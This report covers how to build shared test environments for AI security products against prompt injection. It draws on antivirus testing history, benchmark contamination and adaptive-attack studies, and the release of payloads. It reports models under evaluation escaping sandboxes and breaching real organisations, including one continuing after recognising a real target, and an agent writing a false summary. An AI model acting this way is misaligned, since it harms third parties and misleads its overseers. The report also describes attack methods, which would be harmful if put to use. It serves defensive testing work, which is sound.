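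Han and colleagues found such a difference when they ran OpenClaw with a commercial hosted Qwen model and with a smaller one on their own computer. In one task, the link led to the wrong research paper. OpenClaw detected the mismatch and stopped when it used the hosted model, but with the local model it downloaded the file and wrote a false summary. OpenClaw's published result on that measure is zero, even though it handled the task correctly with the hosted model. The two models also differed in size and generation, so this isn't evidence that open-weight models are worse in general.

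A defence's effect can carry over between models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated their tests with three open-weight models, and the filters greatly reduced attack success with each. A drop from 58% to nearly zero is easy to reproduce, but a gap of three percentage points between two good products might disappear with a different model.

Builders should use an open-weight model for the main shared score and have testers report a second, dated score with a current hosted model. If products rank the same way with both, buyers have more reason to trust the main score. When the open-weight model becomes too old, laboratories can test the same products with the old and new models for one round to see how the scores change.

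### Real or simulated tools

A simulated tool is code that imitates a real tool's output. For example, a simulated mail tool might return "message sent" without sending anything. Such tools are cheap and safe, and they behave the same way in every laboratory. But the test harness can check only whether the agent asked to send a message, not whether the message would have reached the attacker.

Simulated tools can also favour controls inside the agent, which would work normally even if no message crosses the network and no real program opens a file. Under those conditions, a gateway has nothing to inspect and a product that watches the computer's files has nothing to detect, so a control inside the agent might win for that reason alone.

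The best compromise is to run a real mail server, browser and database on a closed network and fill them with synthetic data. The tester then needs to simulate only the services they can't host, such as a bank. AMTSO accepts simulated parts but wants testers to report which behaviours were real, which tool calls were simulated and which outside services they controlled.

### Testing different kinds of product fairly

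AMTSO's principle that equal protection should earn equal scores only works if every product can do its job in the environment, and each type of product needs something different from it.

| Product | What the environment must provide |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | A point where the agent submits text and obeys the verdict |
| Gateway | Model and tool traffic that crosses a network and that the gateway can decrypt |
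| In-agent control | An agent host with a hook before each tool call |
| Endpoint or browser component | Real files, programs and browser sessions on a supported operating system |

The reference environment will probably need several agent hosts, because some in-agent controls support only particular agents. Testers can then run the same gateway with every host. Any large difference in the gateway's scores would come from the hosts, and testers could account for it when they compare in-agent controls on different hosts.

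A badly connected product looks like one that misses every attack. Before the test, the tester can give each product a temporary rule to block one harmless tool call and check that the product blocks it. Vendors should also have a chance to inspect the connection before scoring starts.

Some products ask the user before they allow an action, which AMTSO counts as a form of prevention. To test them, the harness needs a scripted user to answer these requests. The script should approve only what the task requires, because the products will never stop an attack if it approves everything, and refusing everything would interrupt harmless work as well as stop every attack they ask about. Real users are less careful, so testers should publish the wording of the requests for readers to judge.

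Testers should also record delays. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the attack runs on two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks took 8,417 seconds with CaMeL and 3,348 seconds with the researchers' own filters. AMTSO advises judging a delay by the operation it affects, since a user may accept a longer wait when connecting a new tool than when sending a chat message.

### The IETF draft

In July 2026, Han and colleagues at China Mobile submitted their benchmark, draft-han-bmwg-agent-security-benchmark, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF says people should cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Internet-Drafts last six months at most, and this one expires on 6 January 2027.

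The draft is meant for the IETF's Benchmarking Methodology Working Group, but the group has not adopted it, so its name doesn't begin with "draft-ietf" as adopted drafts' names do. Its intended status is Informational, so it wouldn't become an internet standard even if the IETF published it in final form.

The draft covers the security of agents, not of the products that protect them. It defines 55 measures: 10 for the model, 14 for the agent's interactions, 9 for its long-term operation and 22 for basics such as permissions and the supply chain. Each measure is the share of test cases that the agent passes, and a case that times out counts as a failure. Testers combine the measures into a score out of 100, where 80 or more means low risk and below 60 means high risk.

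Some of the draft's rules would suit a shared environment. Testers may use outside inputs only if they can control and reproduce them, must physically separate the test from production systems, and should publish the set-up and its limits with the score. But the draft names no standard model and includes no baseline runs or reset procedure. Its network diagram also connects the agent's tools to the "real world", without rules for outbound connections during a test.

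Testers may also change the weights to suit the agent and its use. For OpenClaw, the draft's weights and its scores for the four groups of measures give a total of 15.5, while *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Chen's slides for an IETF meeting, gives 9.09. The weights on the slides add up to 102%, but that alone doesn't explain the gap.

Two other July 2026 proposals concern agents that manage computer networks. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations* (Contreras, 2026) is another individual draft for the same working group. *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) proposes a common file format that would describe each task's starting state and include tests that software can run. Builders of a security environment could borrow that idea so that laboratories could exchange whole cases, not just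 payloads.

### Keeping the attacks inside

The product under test can't be part of the containment, since the tester turns it off for the baseline runs.

The environment's network should refuse every outbound connection by default and log each attempt, as a security specialist at the software company Black Duck recommends in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Hosted models and cloud-based products need exceptions, and the tester can send their traffic through a relay that the agent can't alter and that connects only to approved addresses.

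The attacker's mailbox, web pages and tool servers should run on the tester's own machines. Builders should also check the names they invent, because a made-up company may share its name with a real one. For domains, they can use names that they own or names ending in ".test", which nobody can register. The ".test" names are safer, but they may reveal to an agent or product that it is being tested.

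The invented passwords and keys don't work outside the environment, but the key for a paid hosted model is real, and builders may forget about it. If the relay adds this key to each request, the agent never holds it and can't leak it.

### Testing the containment

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security evaluations (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment and then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

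Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the incidents on a misconfigured environment at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they didn't. Neither company knew this until late July, although the earliest incident dated from April. In one incident, a model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

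Testers can't rely on a model to stop when its target is real. Of three Anthropic models, one continued after recognising that its target was real, another wrongly convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and only the newest stopped once it realised that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

These models had instructions to break into computers and ran without some of the usual safeguards. An email assistant summarising messages is much less likely to attack a stranger's computer. But a test of security products still uses attacks that work, and agents that write code or browse the web can do far more than send mail.

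Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Trying to connect to the internet from the test machines should have revealed the open path immediately.

A mistake in a shared environment could affect many laboratories. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that models being tested for OpenAI and Meta also got out of Irregular's environments, and that Irregular hasn't published the total number of incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mentions only "a few interactions" in which internet access was unintentionally available.

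Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular attributes the incidents to "human oversight" and argues that testers need to give models internet access to measure their hacking ability fully. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by UK AISI in which a model with permitted internet access took unauthorised actions online. Testers of security products have less need for internet access because they can host the web pages and services that their test cases require.

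Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. For a shared environment, these lessons suggest five checks:

1. Before testing, try to reach a tester-owned outside address from every machine the agent can use, including the tool servers. A check from the administrator's computer isn't enough.
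2. Confirm that the network log recorded each blocked attempt.
3. Search for real organisations, domains and software packages that share a name with anything in the synthetic data.
4. During the test, stop the run automatically if anything contacts an address that isn't on the list.
5. Afterwards, compare all outbound traffic with the list before publishing any results.

Builders can include these checks in the harness and prevent it from starting if the first two fail. Laboratories should repeat them whenever they install another product, because the installation may open a new connection.

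## Keeping scores meaningful once the set is published

Once builders publish a test set, vendors can tune their products on it and attackers can design attacks it doesn't cover. Scores may then rise without making customers any safer.

### Three ways a public set loses value

Contamination means that a vendor has trained or tuned its product on test items or close copies of them. This can happen by accident, because people copy public attack texts between collections, and a vendor that downloads a collection may not know that it contains test items.

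A test is saturated when nearly every product scores close to the maximum. The products may deserve their scores, but buyers can no longer use the test to choose between them. In a set of 200 attacks, a product that scores 99% stops only two more attacks than a product that scores 98%.

A set also loses value when attackers change their methods, because it then measures protection against attacks that few people still use.

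All three problems can produce scores near 100%, so testers need other evidence to tell them apart.

| Problem | What the results look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A product does much better on the public cases than on equally hard cases its vendor hasn't seen | Test it on secret cases |
| Saturation | All the products score near the maximum, on public cases and on new cases of the same kind | Test them with stronger attacks |
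| Attackers move on | Scores stay high, but customers suffer attacks of kinds that aren't in the set | Compare the set with recent incidents |

### An audit of one model's training data

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 guard models, which judge whether a text is safe, on 19 groups of benchmarks. One of the 35 was the researchers' own new model, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also searched that model's training data for the test items and published what they found.

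One study compared the test items with 736,803 texts from the training data, looking for exact copies and shared sequences of words. It checked this method by putting known test items back into the data. Intact copies scored 1, meaning complete overlap, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off scored at least 0.7. Four benchmarks overlapped noticeably with the training data.

| Benchmark | Items that overlap | Effect of removing overlapping items |
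|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | At least 27.1% | Share of attacks caught stays at 99.9% |
| Aegis-2.0 (prompts) | 21.3% | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval (attacks) | 10.0% | Share of attacks caught falls from 80.6% to 78.4% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by no more than 0.017 |

The effects are small, but they don't rule out harm from contamination. Even after a copied item is removed from the score, what the model learned from it may help with similar items that remain. On the Russian set, the model missed only four of 4,417 attacks, so removing items could hardly change the result. Oblakov and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat that score as independent evidence of how the model handles new attacks.

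The search also missed some overlap. The English and Russian prompt-injection sets are translations of the same items, but only 0.07% of the English set appeared to overlap with the training data. A vendor could therefore pass this kind of audit after training on translated or disguised copies of the test items.

Excluding test items from training was also difficult. The team tried to remove Aegis-2.0 items from the training data, but 21.3% of the benchmark's prompts still overlapped with that data. For most of the data, the removal rule deleted only exact copies of whole messages, because a stricter rule also deleted too many useful harmless examples. A vendor may therefore believe it has excluded a published set when it has not.

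HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of the 35 models overall, but fifth on the 16 public groups alone. It fell because its makers had assembled the other three groups and used them during development. The audit couldn't produce a corrected ranking because Oblakov and colleagues had no access to the other 34 models' training data. They knew, however, that the training data of one competitor, a Nemotron guard, overlapped with Aegis-2.0's test items. That guard had the highest score on Aegis-2.0 prompts in their detailed comparison of 15 models.

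### When a gap shows tuning

Testers can't inspect most vendors' training data, but they can compare scores on public and fresh cases. Suppose a product stops 98% of 200 public attacks and 80% of 200 fresh ones, a gap of 18 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) = 3.0 points

The gap is therefore 18 points, plus or minus 6 at 95% confidence, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

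A product may score lower on fresh attacks than on the published set because the fresh attacks are harder. Builders often write new attacks because the old ones have become too easy, so this is a serious possibility. The gap is evidence of tuning to the published set only if the two sets are equally hard.

A tester can check this with a product whose makers can't have seen either set, such as an old version saved before the public set came out. If the old version stops 80% of both sets, the fresh attacks are probably no harder, and the whole 18-point gap still needs another explanation. If it stops 90% of the public attacks and 80% of the fresh ones, difficulty accounts for about 10 points. The remaining 8 points are within the margin of error, which is about 9 points because all four scores are uncertain, so the tester can't claim to have found tuning.

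Builders can avoid most of this problem by collecting 400 attacks at once, splitting them at random while keeping related attacks together, and publishing only one half. The halves will then differ in difficulty only by chance.

A gap between scores on reserved and development data can be misleading, because it can come from differences in the data as well as from tuning. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before developing their model, then tested the finished model on them once. It wrongly flagged 56% of the safe replies, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets used during development. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it may not be due to tuning. The safe replies in the reserved set were role-play responses to attempts to make a model break its rules, and such replies may be unusually hard to classify. The model also missed fewer attacks in the reserved set's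 requests (9%) than in those of the two development sets (11% and 21%).

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how a particular defence behaves. No published set can contain such attacks, because they depend on the product being tested.

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a platform for combining different attacks, defences and tasks. They tested eight defences on 13 datasets of ordinary work, such as answering questions and summarising documents. One of their attacks used a fixed template that combined several known tricks. In another, a small open model rewrote the attack text and revised it based on the defence's responses. The table shows averages across the 13 datasets.

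| Defence | Score on ordinary tasks, no attack | Attack success, fixed template | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |

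The defenses' ranking changed as well as their scores. PISanitizer was second best against the fixed template but sixth against the adaptive attack. AttentionTracker stopped nearly every attack but also prevented most ordinary work.

Geng's team also tested the defences on two older benchmarks with fixed attacks, Open-Prompt-Injection and SEP. No attack in either benchmark succeeded against PromptGuard or PIGuard. Both benchmarks are saturated for these detectors, and a buyer who relied on them would not learn that most adaptive attacks succeed.

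In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the search method that seemed most likely to find a successful attack, and they ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

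The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also beat three detectors, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless, so the detectors couldn't have flagged them without raising many more false alarms.

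Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different tasks. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. The results are good evidence that the original tests were too weak, but a customer can't use them to predict how often attacks will succeed in practice.

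Fixed and adaptive rates also measure slightly different things. The tester usually counts the result of one text for a fixed attack, whereas an adaptive attacker tries many texts and needs only one to work. If a product stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has an 88% chance of success (1 − 0.9²⁰) without learning anything from the failures. This may be partly why the adaptive attack in PIArena did better even when there was no defence to adapt to. Testers can separate the effect of repeated attempts from that of feedback by also trying 20 rewordings made without feedback from the product.

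A fixed set is still useful for measuring protection against people who reuse known attacks. Nasr's team says detectors can block unsophisticated attackers. A product that fails on the set is probably poor, but passing doesn't show whether it would resist someone who keeps trying.

### What happened to the WildList

A published set can also become outdated when attackers change their methods. Geng and colleagues tried planting text that gave the model a false answer to the user's question, sometimes without any instruction. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard. Geng's team cites OpenAI's 2026 observation that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception of people. A corpus of blatant instructions would be a poor test of defences against such attacks.

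Antivirus testers had all three problems with the WildList, a shared list of viruses known to be infecting people's computers. According to Bontchev's *The WildList*, the researcher Joe Wells started the list in about 1993 after noticing that only a few of the thousands of known viruses caused real infections. Volunteers, many of them from antivirus companies, reported the viruses they received. Testers adopted the list because it let them concentrate on the viruses users were likely to encounter, and some based their certificates on it alone.

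By 1999, the list held two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses. Most products in one magazine's comparative tests detected close to 100% of the listed viruses, so readers couldn't tell which products were better. One large vendor said publicly it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Bontchev, who worked for another vendor, recommended using the list only to identify bad products. Passing would mean that a product was worth considering, and testers would need a much larger collection to find out whether it was good.

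Criminals then moved on to malware that the list didn't cover. The list accepted only programs that copy themselves, but 83% of the new malware one vendor found in the first half of 2007 consisted of Trojan horses, which don't. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!*, calculated that the list had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995. Their laboratory, AV-Test, was by then receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, though many were variants of the same programs.

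The list also came out late, usually about 40 days after the end of the month it covered, and some testers used a version another three months older to give vendors time to catch up. Vendors could get the samples before the tests, so a high score partly showed that they had added them to their products.

Abrams (2007), who worked for the vendor Eset, reports in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* that almost all the researchers and testers at a 2007 workshop agreed that the list no longer measured how well products protected users. But another writer argued a month later that the list was more relevant than ever.

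Harley and Lee later reported that most mainstream testers had added or switched entirely to dynamic tests, which examine how a product responds to malware as it runs. After the WildList ended, AMTSO created a successor called ThreatList but halted the project after trials in 2024 and 2025. It still runs a separate sharing system, the Real-Time Threat List, which was receiving more than 75,000 new samples a month by April 2025, according to AMTSO (2025). AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests* confirms that at least one laboratory uses that list for certification.

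A continuous supply of malware samples keeps up with attackers much better than a fixed list, but two laboratories that draw from it in different weeks will test products against different samples. AI security testers would face the same choice between fresh attacks and comparable scores.

### Remedies and their costs

Secret test cases, known as a held-out set, are the best protection against contamination. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, keeps some prompts hidden. But secret cases don't stay secret for long once testers use them, because a vendor's cloud service may retain each payload it receives. Testers also need plenty of cases, because a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points with 50 cases and 6 points with 200.

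Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't check the cases, and a vendor can't properly dispute a result without seeing the attack. The tester can reveal disputed cases afterwards, but then has to replace them.

As an alternative, Marx and Dessmann suggested testing each product as it stood at the end of the month the list covered, so that vendors would have had no chance to add the listed samples first. This works for software that testers can save, but they usually can't recover last month's version of a cloud service. They can get much the same result by running every product on the new cases just before publishing them.

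Replacing cases on a schedule limits how long any one of them can influence the scores. For example, builders could keep 800 payloads and replace 200 of them every six months, so that each lasts two years. If half the candidates fail the baseline runs, builders would have to collect and check 400 each time. The other 600 payloads would stay the same, so testers could still compare results between consecutive versions. This work would take a lot of people's time, and volunteers may lose interest. In May 2007, the WildList named 84 reporters, but only 11 of them reported anything.

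Retirement dates remove cases that no longer matter. According to eWeek, to earn the VB100 certificate, an antivirus product had to detect every WildList sample without raising a false alarm on clean files. The magazine complained that a product for Windows XP or Vista could therefore fail for missing a virus that almost certainly ran only on much older versions of Windows.

But builders shouldn't retire an attack just because nobody reports it any more. Bontchev describes an experiment with a virus called Cascade, which people had stopped reporting and some thought extinct. The researcher Alan Solomon deliberately released a version of his antivirus product that didn't remove it, and reports started coming in again. The virus had still been spreading, but users had no reason to report it while their software removed it. Builders could therefore keep running a sample of retired payloads and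 report the results separately.

Variants are easy to generate, but vendors can train on the generation method. One test of HiveTraceGuard-Pro disguised Russian text by replacing its letters with those of another keyboard layout. An early version of the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests disguised this way because its training had used a slightly different set of replacements. After the developers matched the training to the test and adjusted the mix of examples, the model missed only 12.5%. They made several changes at once, so the matching may not explain the whole improvement, but a vendor that knew how a shared set generated its variants could also match its training to them.

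The model had not seen lower-case or informal variants in training. It missed 4.6% of harmful requests in lower case, about the same as for unaltered text, but 30.7% of those rewritten in informal language. Testers could therefore keep the rewriting method secret or change it each round.

Adaptive rounds are the best answer to saturation because the attacks become harder as products improve, but they are also the most expensive and the hardest to repeat. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A laboratory that hires better attackers will find more weaknesses, even in the same product. Laboratories can make automated rounds more comparable by using the same attack software, number of attempts and feedback from the product. Human rounds are probably better for finding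 weaknesses than for ranking products.

### Linking private sets through common cases

With all these remedies, laboratories use different attacks, so their scores are no longer comparable. They can make the scores partly comparable again by adding the same small group of cases to every private set. Exam organisations similarly repeat questions to compare one year's paper with another's.

The common cases show whether one private set is harder than another. In this example, each laboratory tests one product on 100 common attacks and 200 private ones. The odds are the share of attacks stopped divided by the share missed.

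| | Common attacks stopped | Private attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1, product A | 80% (odds of 4) | 90% (odds of 9) |
| Laboratory 2, product B | 70% (odds of 2.33) | 70% (odds of 2.33) |

A's private score is 20 points higher than B's. But A's odds were 2.25 times as high on laboratory 1's private attacks as on the common ones, so those private attacks were easier. If the same ratio holds for B, its odds on laboratory 1's private attacks would be 2.33 × 2.25 = 5.25, or a score of 84%, which would reduce the gap to 6 points.

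The adjustment adds uncertainty. With these numbers of attacks, B's estimated score could be anywhere from about 70% to 92%, so the laboratories can't say which product is better. They could narrow the range by using more cases in common and each testing several products.

The method also assumes that the difference in difficulty between the common and private attacks is about the same for every product. This assumption fails if the common attacks all arrive by email and one private set consists of attacks on coding agents, because a product may be good at stopping one kind and poor at stopping the other. The common attacks should therefore contain the same mix of types as the private sets.

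Contamination of the common cases is worse, because the adjustment inflates the contaminated product's score. Suppose B's vendor trains on the common attacks, and B now stops 95% of them but still only 70% of laboratory 2's private attacks. The private attacks then appear much harder than the common ones, so B's estimated score on laboratory 1's set rises to 98%, although B is no better at stopping new attacks. The common cases need at least as much protection as the private ones, which is difficult when every laboratory uses them. Replacing some of them each round would limit the damage.

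The calculation is also impossible if a product stops every common attack, because its odds are then infinite and the laboratory can't tell how much harder its private attacks are. The common attacks should therefore be ones that most products sometimes miss.

Finally, the common cases have to be identical. Bontchev's company once lost marks for missing One_Half, a virus on the WildList, because the testers had used a different variant from the one listed. Comparing file fingerprints would reveal such a mix-up, but not a difference in the environment that made an attack easier to stop. Laboratories should therefore also compare their results on each common attack. If an attack is unusually easy or hard to stop in one laboratory, they should leave it out of the adjustment until they know why.

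## Deciding which payloads can be released, and to whom

Payloads are the riskiest part of a shared set to publish because some would work as well on other people's AI assistants as they do in a laboratory. AMTSO's June draft advises testers to disclose new attack methods and product bypasses responsibly and have them fixed before publishing, or to redact the details. It doesn't explain how to recognise payloads that need this treatment. Builders can decide by considering how much a release would add to what attackers already have.

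### Five kinds of payload

| Kind | Possible harm outside the test | What sharing it adds to comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Inert marker, a fixed string that products agree to flag | Almost none, though someone could plant it to cause false alarms | Confirms that each product is connected, but not that it is any good |
| Text that works only in the test environment | Little at first, but an attacker could adapt it | A lot, because testers can run complete attacks |
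| Text that works on deployed products | Stolen data or unauthorised actions | A lot, and it is closest to what customers face |
| Malicious tool server or package | Could compromise anyone who installs it | Essential for products that check tools, of little use for others |
| Code that runs | Damaged files or accounts, including a careless tester's own | Little for products that judge the agent's actions, more for those that inspect files |

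Builders can't easily be sure that a payload works only in the test environment. It may name an invented contract and an invented address, but an attacker can change those in seconds. The risk depends on whether the trick works on products that people use, which builders can test on current assistants with their own accounts. If it fails 40 times in a row on one assistant, its true success rate there could still be as high as 7%, so an attacker who sent it to 10,000 users of that assistant might succeed with up to 700.

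Payloads that builders validated on an old open-weight model are more likely to be harmless against other models. But Chang and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes rewrite an outdated payload into one that succeeds, so releasing it can still save an attacker some work.

AMTSO's validity rule makes the problem worse, because a payload that passes its baseline runs more reliably is probably also more useful to an attacker. Bazinska and colleagues cautiously withheld the strongest attacks for b3, but this means outsiders who use the weaker ones are running an easier test.

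Builders should share malicious tool servers and packages as source files that run only on the tester's own machines. They should never upload them to a public package registry, where strangers might install them, as happened in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

Builders can often replace malicious code with a harmless script that only leaves a marker file. This works for testing a product that decides whether the agent should run downloaded scripts at all. It is unfair to a product that inspects the script itself, since that product may correctly judge it harmless.

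### Lessons from the EICAR test file

Antivirus researchers dealt with a similar problem in the early 1990s. Users wanted to check that their antivirus software was working, but nobody could responsibly send them a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares using a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR (then the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research) and CARO, an informal group of researchers, produced a 68-character program that only displays a message, and most vendors agreed to detect it as if it were a virus. The program is plain text, so a helpdesk could read it to a user over the telephone.

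Detecting the file shows only that a scanner is installed and active, according to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2012). It doesn't show that the user has configured the scanner properly or that the scanner can detect a single real virus. Testers can still use the file before a proper test. Virus Bulletin's laboratory scans it as one of the first steps in setting up a product for the VB100 test (Grooten, *Throwback Thursday*, 2018).

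An equivalent for AI security products would be a harmless phrase that all vendors agree their products should flag. A tester could put it in an email, a tool description and a tool call to find out which of them a product inspects. EICAR also offers its file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip within a zip, so that users can see how many layers a scanner opens. Builders could likewise hide the phrase in an HTML comment or an attachment. A product that flagged none of these copies would probably be connected incorrectly, and the tester could fix the connection before scoring the product.

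The phrase would need a strict definition. EICAR's original definition allowed other content after the 68 characters. Someone then wrote a worm that began with those characters, and many products wrongly identified it as the test file. In 2003 EICAR and the vendors limited the file to 128 characters and allowed only blank characters after the original string.

Builders can't impose the same limit on an email, which always contains other text. If products treated any email with the phrase as a test and let it through, attackers would add the phrase to real attacks. Products should therefore raise an alert for the phrase and still inspect everything else. Someone could also plant the phrase in another person's document to get that document blocked, and Grooten notes that the EICAR string has not always been used harmlessly.

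If a shared set contains harmless payloads made to look more like attacks, it could reward AI security products for blocking harmless text. AMTSO describes a similar problem with a commercial program called Rosenthal's Virus Simulator. Some testers used it to compare antivirus products, falsely assuming that a product able to detect a virus should also detect an imitation. Vendors then had to add detection for harmless files to avoid losing marks.

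Testers can instead write new, working attacks, but antivirus researchers have long disputed this practice. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2009) calls the ethics of creating malware for tests one of the industry's most hotly debated issues. After Consumer Reports had viruses created for a test, critics mainly objected that the new malware might escape and that the method was worse than the alternatives, according to an eWeek columnist who thought the outcry was an overreaction.

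By 2012, antivirus laboratories were receiving tens or hundreds of thousands of unique malicious files a day, so AMTSO had little reason to want more. AI security testers have no comparable supply of real attacks, which gives them a better reason to write their own, although those attacks could still escape.

### Disabled files and extracted features

Malware researchers have found two other ways to share dangerous material. One is to release data about programs without releasing the programs. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) did this for 1.1 million Windows programs, publishing a fingerprint of each and a list of its features, such as its size, the text it contains and the system functions it uses. Researchers could then train and compare detectors on the same data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including some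 malware that antivirus products had initially missed.

In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) released features for almost 20 million files, along with about 10 million pieces of malware that they had disabled by changing two fields in each file's header. Windows won't run the altered files, though someone with enough skill could repair them. Researchers can study the files' contents, but they can't test how a product responds when the malware runs.

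Neither method transfers well to prompt injection. Builders could publish numerical features of each payload, which researchers could use to compare experimental classifiers, but testing a commercial product or an agent requires the text itself.

Disabling the text is just as difficult. Suppose an email persuades an assistant to send a contract to a stranger. If builders keep the persuasion but ask the assistant to send the word "test" instead, an attacker only has to change the request back. If the builders remove the persuasion, the attack will probably fail its baseline run. A version that still works as a full test of an agent is therefore likely to be useful to an attacker too.

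A disabled payload may be enough to test text classifiers. Builders can check by privately running the original and disabled versions through several products. If the products rank in the same order on both, outsiders can use the disabled set for rough comparisons.

### What INFUSE released

Some researchers release working attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is a published benchmark for agents that work through the command line. It combines 40 ordinary tasks, such as fixing bugs and organising files, with 56 handwritten attacks. The attacks arrive in file names, documents, settings, archives or the output of commands. They are designed to steal data, alter it, gain extra permissions, disable safeguards or bring in malicious software. Without a defence, an average of 19.6% of the attacks succeeded across 19 models.

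Nguyen's team released the software and attacks under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It released recordings of the runs under a licence that requires users to give credit. Anyone can download the material from a public repository.

For its own experiments, the team isolated each run in a fresh container with restricted network access, limited computing power and a main file system that the agent couldn't change. Stolen data went to dead-end destinations, and software packages came from isolated copies of the usual sources. These precautions protected other people during the experiments, but they don't restrict anyone who downloads the attacks.

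Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the payloads "could also be adapted for misuse". They say they released fixed templates, not a model trained to generate attacks, but their code includes a script that uses an established method to add text intended to make a model comply. They don't mention in their ethics section whether they notified the companies whose agents and models they tested.

Careless testing is another risk. In one of the attacks, the agent has to install a package known to be malicious. If a tester repeated this attack with ordinary internet access and the package was still available, the agent could infect the tester's computer.

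The team also took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded on its simple research agent and repeated them, with the same models, on two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Of these, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

The 22.4% figure covers only attacks that had already worked once, so it overstates the chance that a random attack would work. With GPT-5.4, 15% of the attacks in this group succeeded on the research agent, and 16% of the successes that were repeated on Codex CLI worked there too. If attacks that failed on the research agent would also have failed on Codex CLI, only about 2.4% of the group would work on Codex CLI. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code gives 19%. All the repeated attacks came from a group of 20, none of which stole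 data, so the results don't show how often data theft would carry over.

Recordings need as much protection as payloads because they contain the text the agent read, including the attack. A laboratory that publishes its full logs therefore releases its payloads, even if it doesn't publish them separately. INFUSE's labels also show whether the attack worked on a named model.

### Would open release help attackers?

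Attackers can already find plenty of prompt injections in the public LLMail-Inject data, and software such as MetaPI can easily generate new ones. If a payload uses a well-known trick and works no better than public examples, withholding it probably protects very few people.

Restricting access to payloads can also make tests worse. According to AMTSO, established antivirus testers get samples through contracts and membership of trusted groups. Some people without those contacts modified the EICAR file to see how scanners reacted, which told them very little. WeLiveSecurity's *amtso standards and relevance* (2010) discusses others who wrote their own malware because they couldn't get samples.

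Closed collections can also look unfair. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) reports the criticism that shared collections of known malware favour the established vendors who help to assemble them. A new company selling an AI security product might reasonably make the same complaint about payloads that only its larger rivals had seen.

Open release also lets other people check surprising results. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that two guard models reduced attack success only from 58.2% to about 44% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. They caution that the result applies only to the text format and settings they used. Because the attacks are public, the guards' makers can try better settings and dispute the result.

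The published recordings are useful for the same reason. INFUSE used a model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. People reviewed a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases and found that the model had missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks in it. Anyone can score the recordings again with a better judge.

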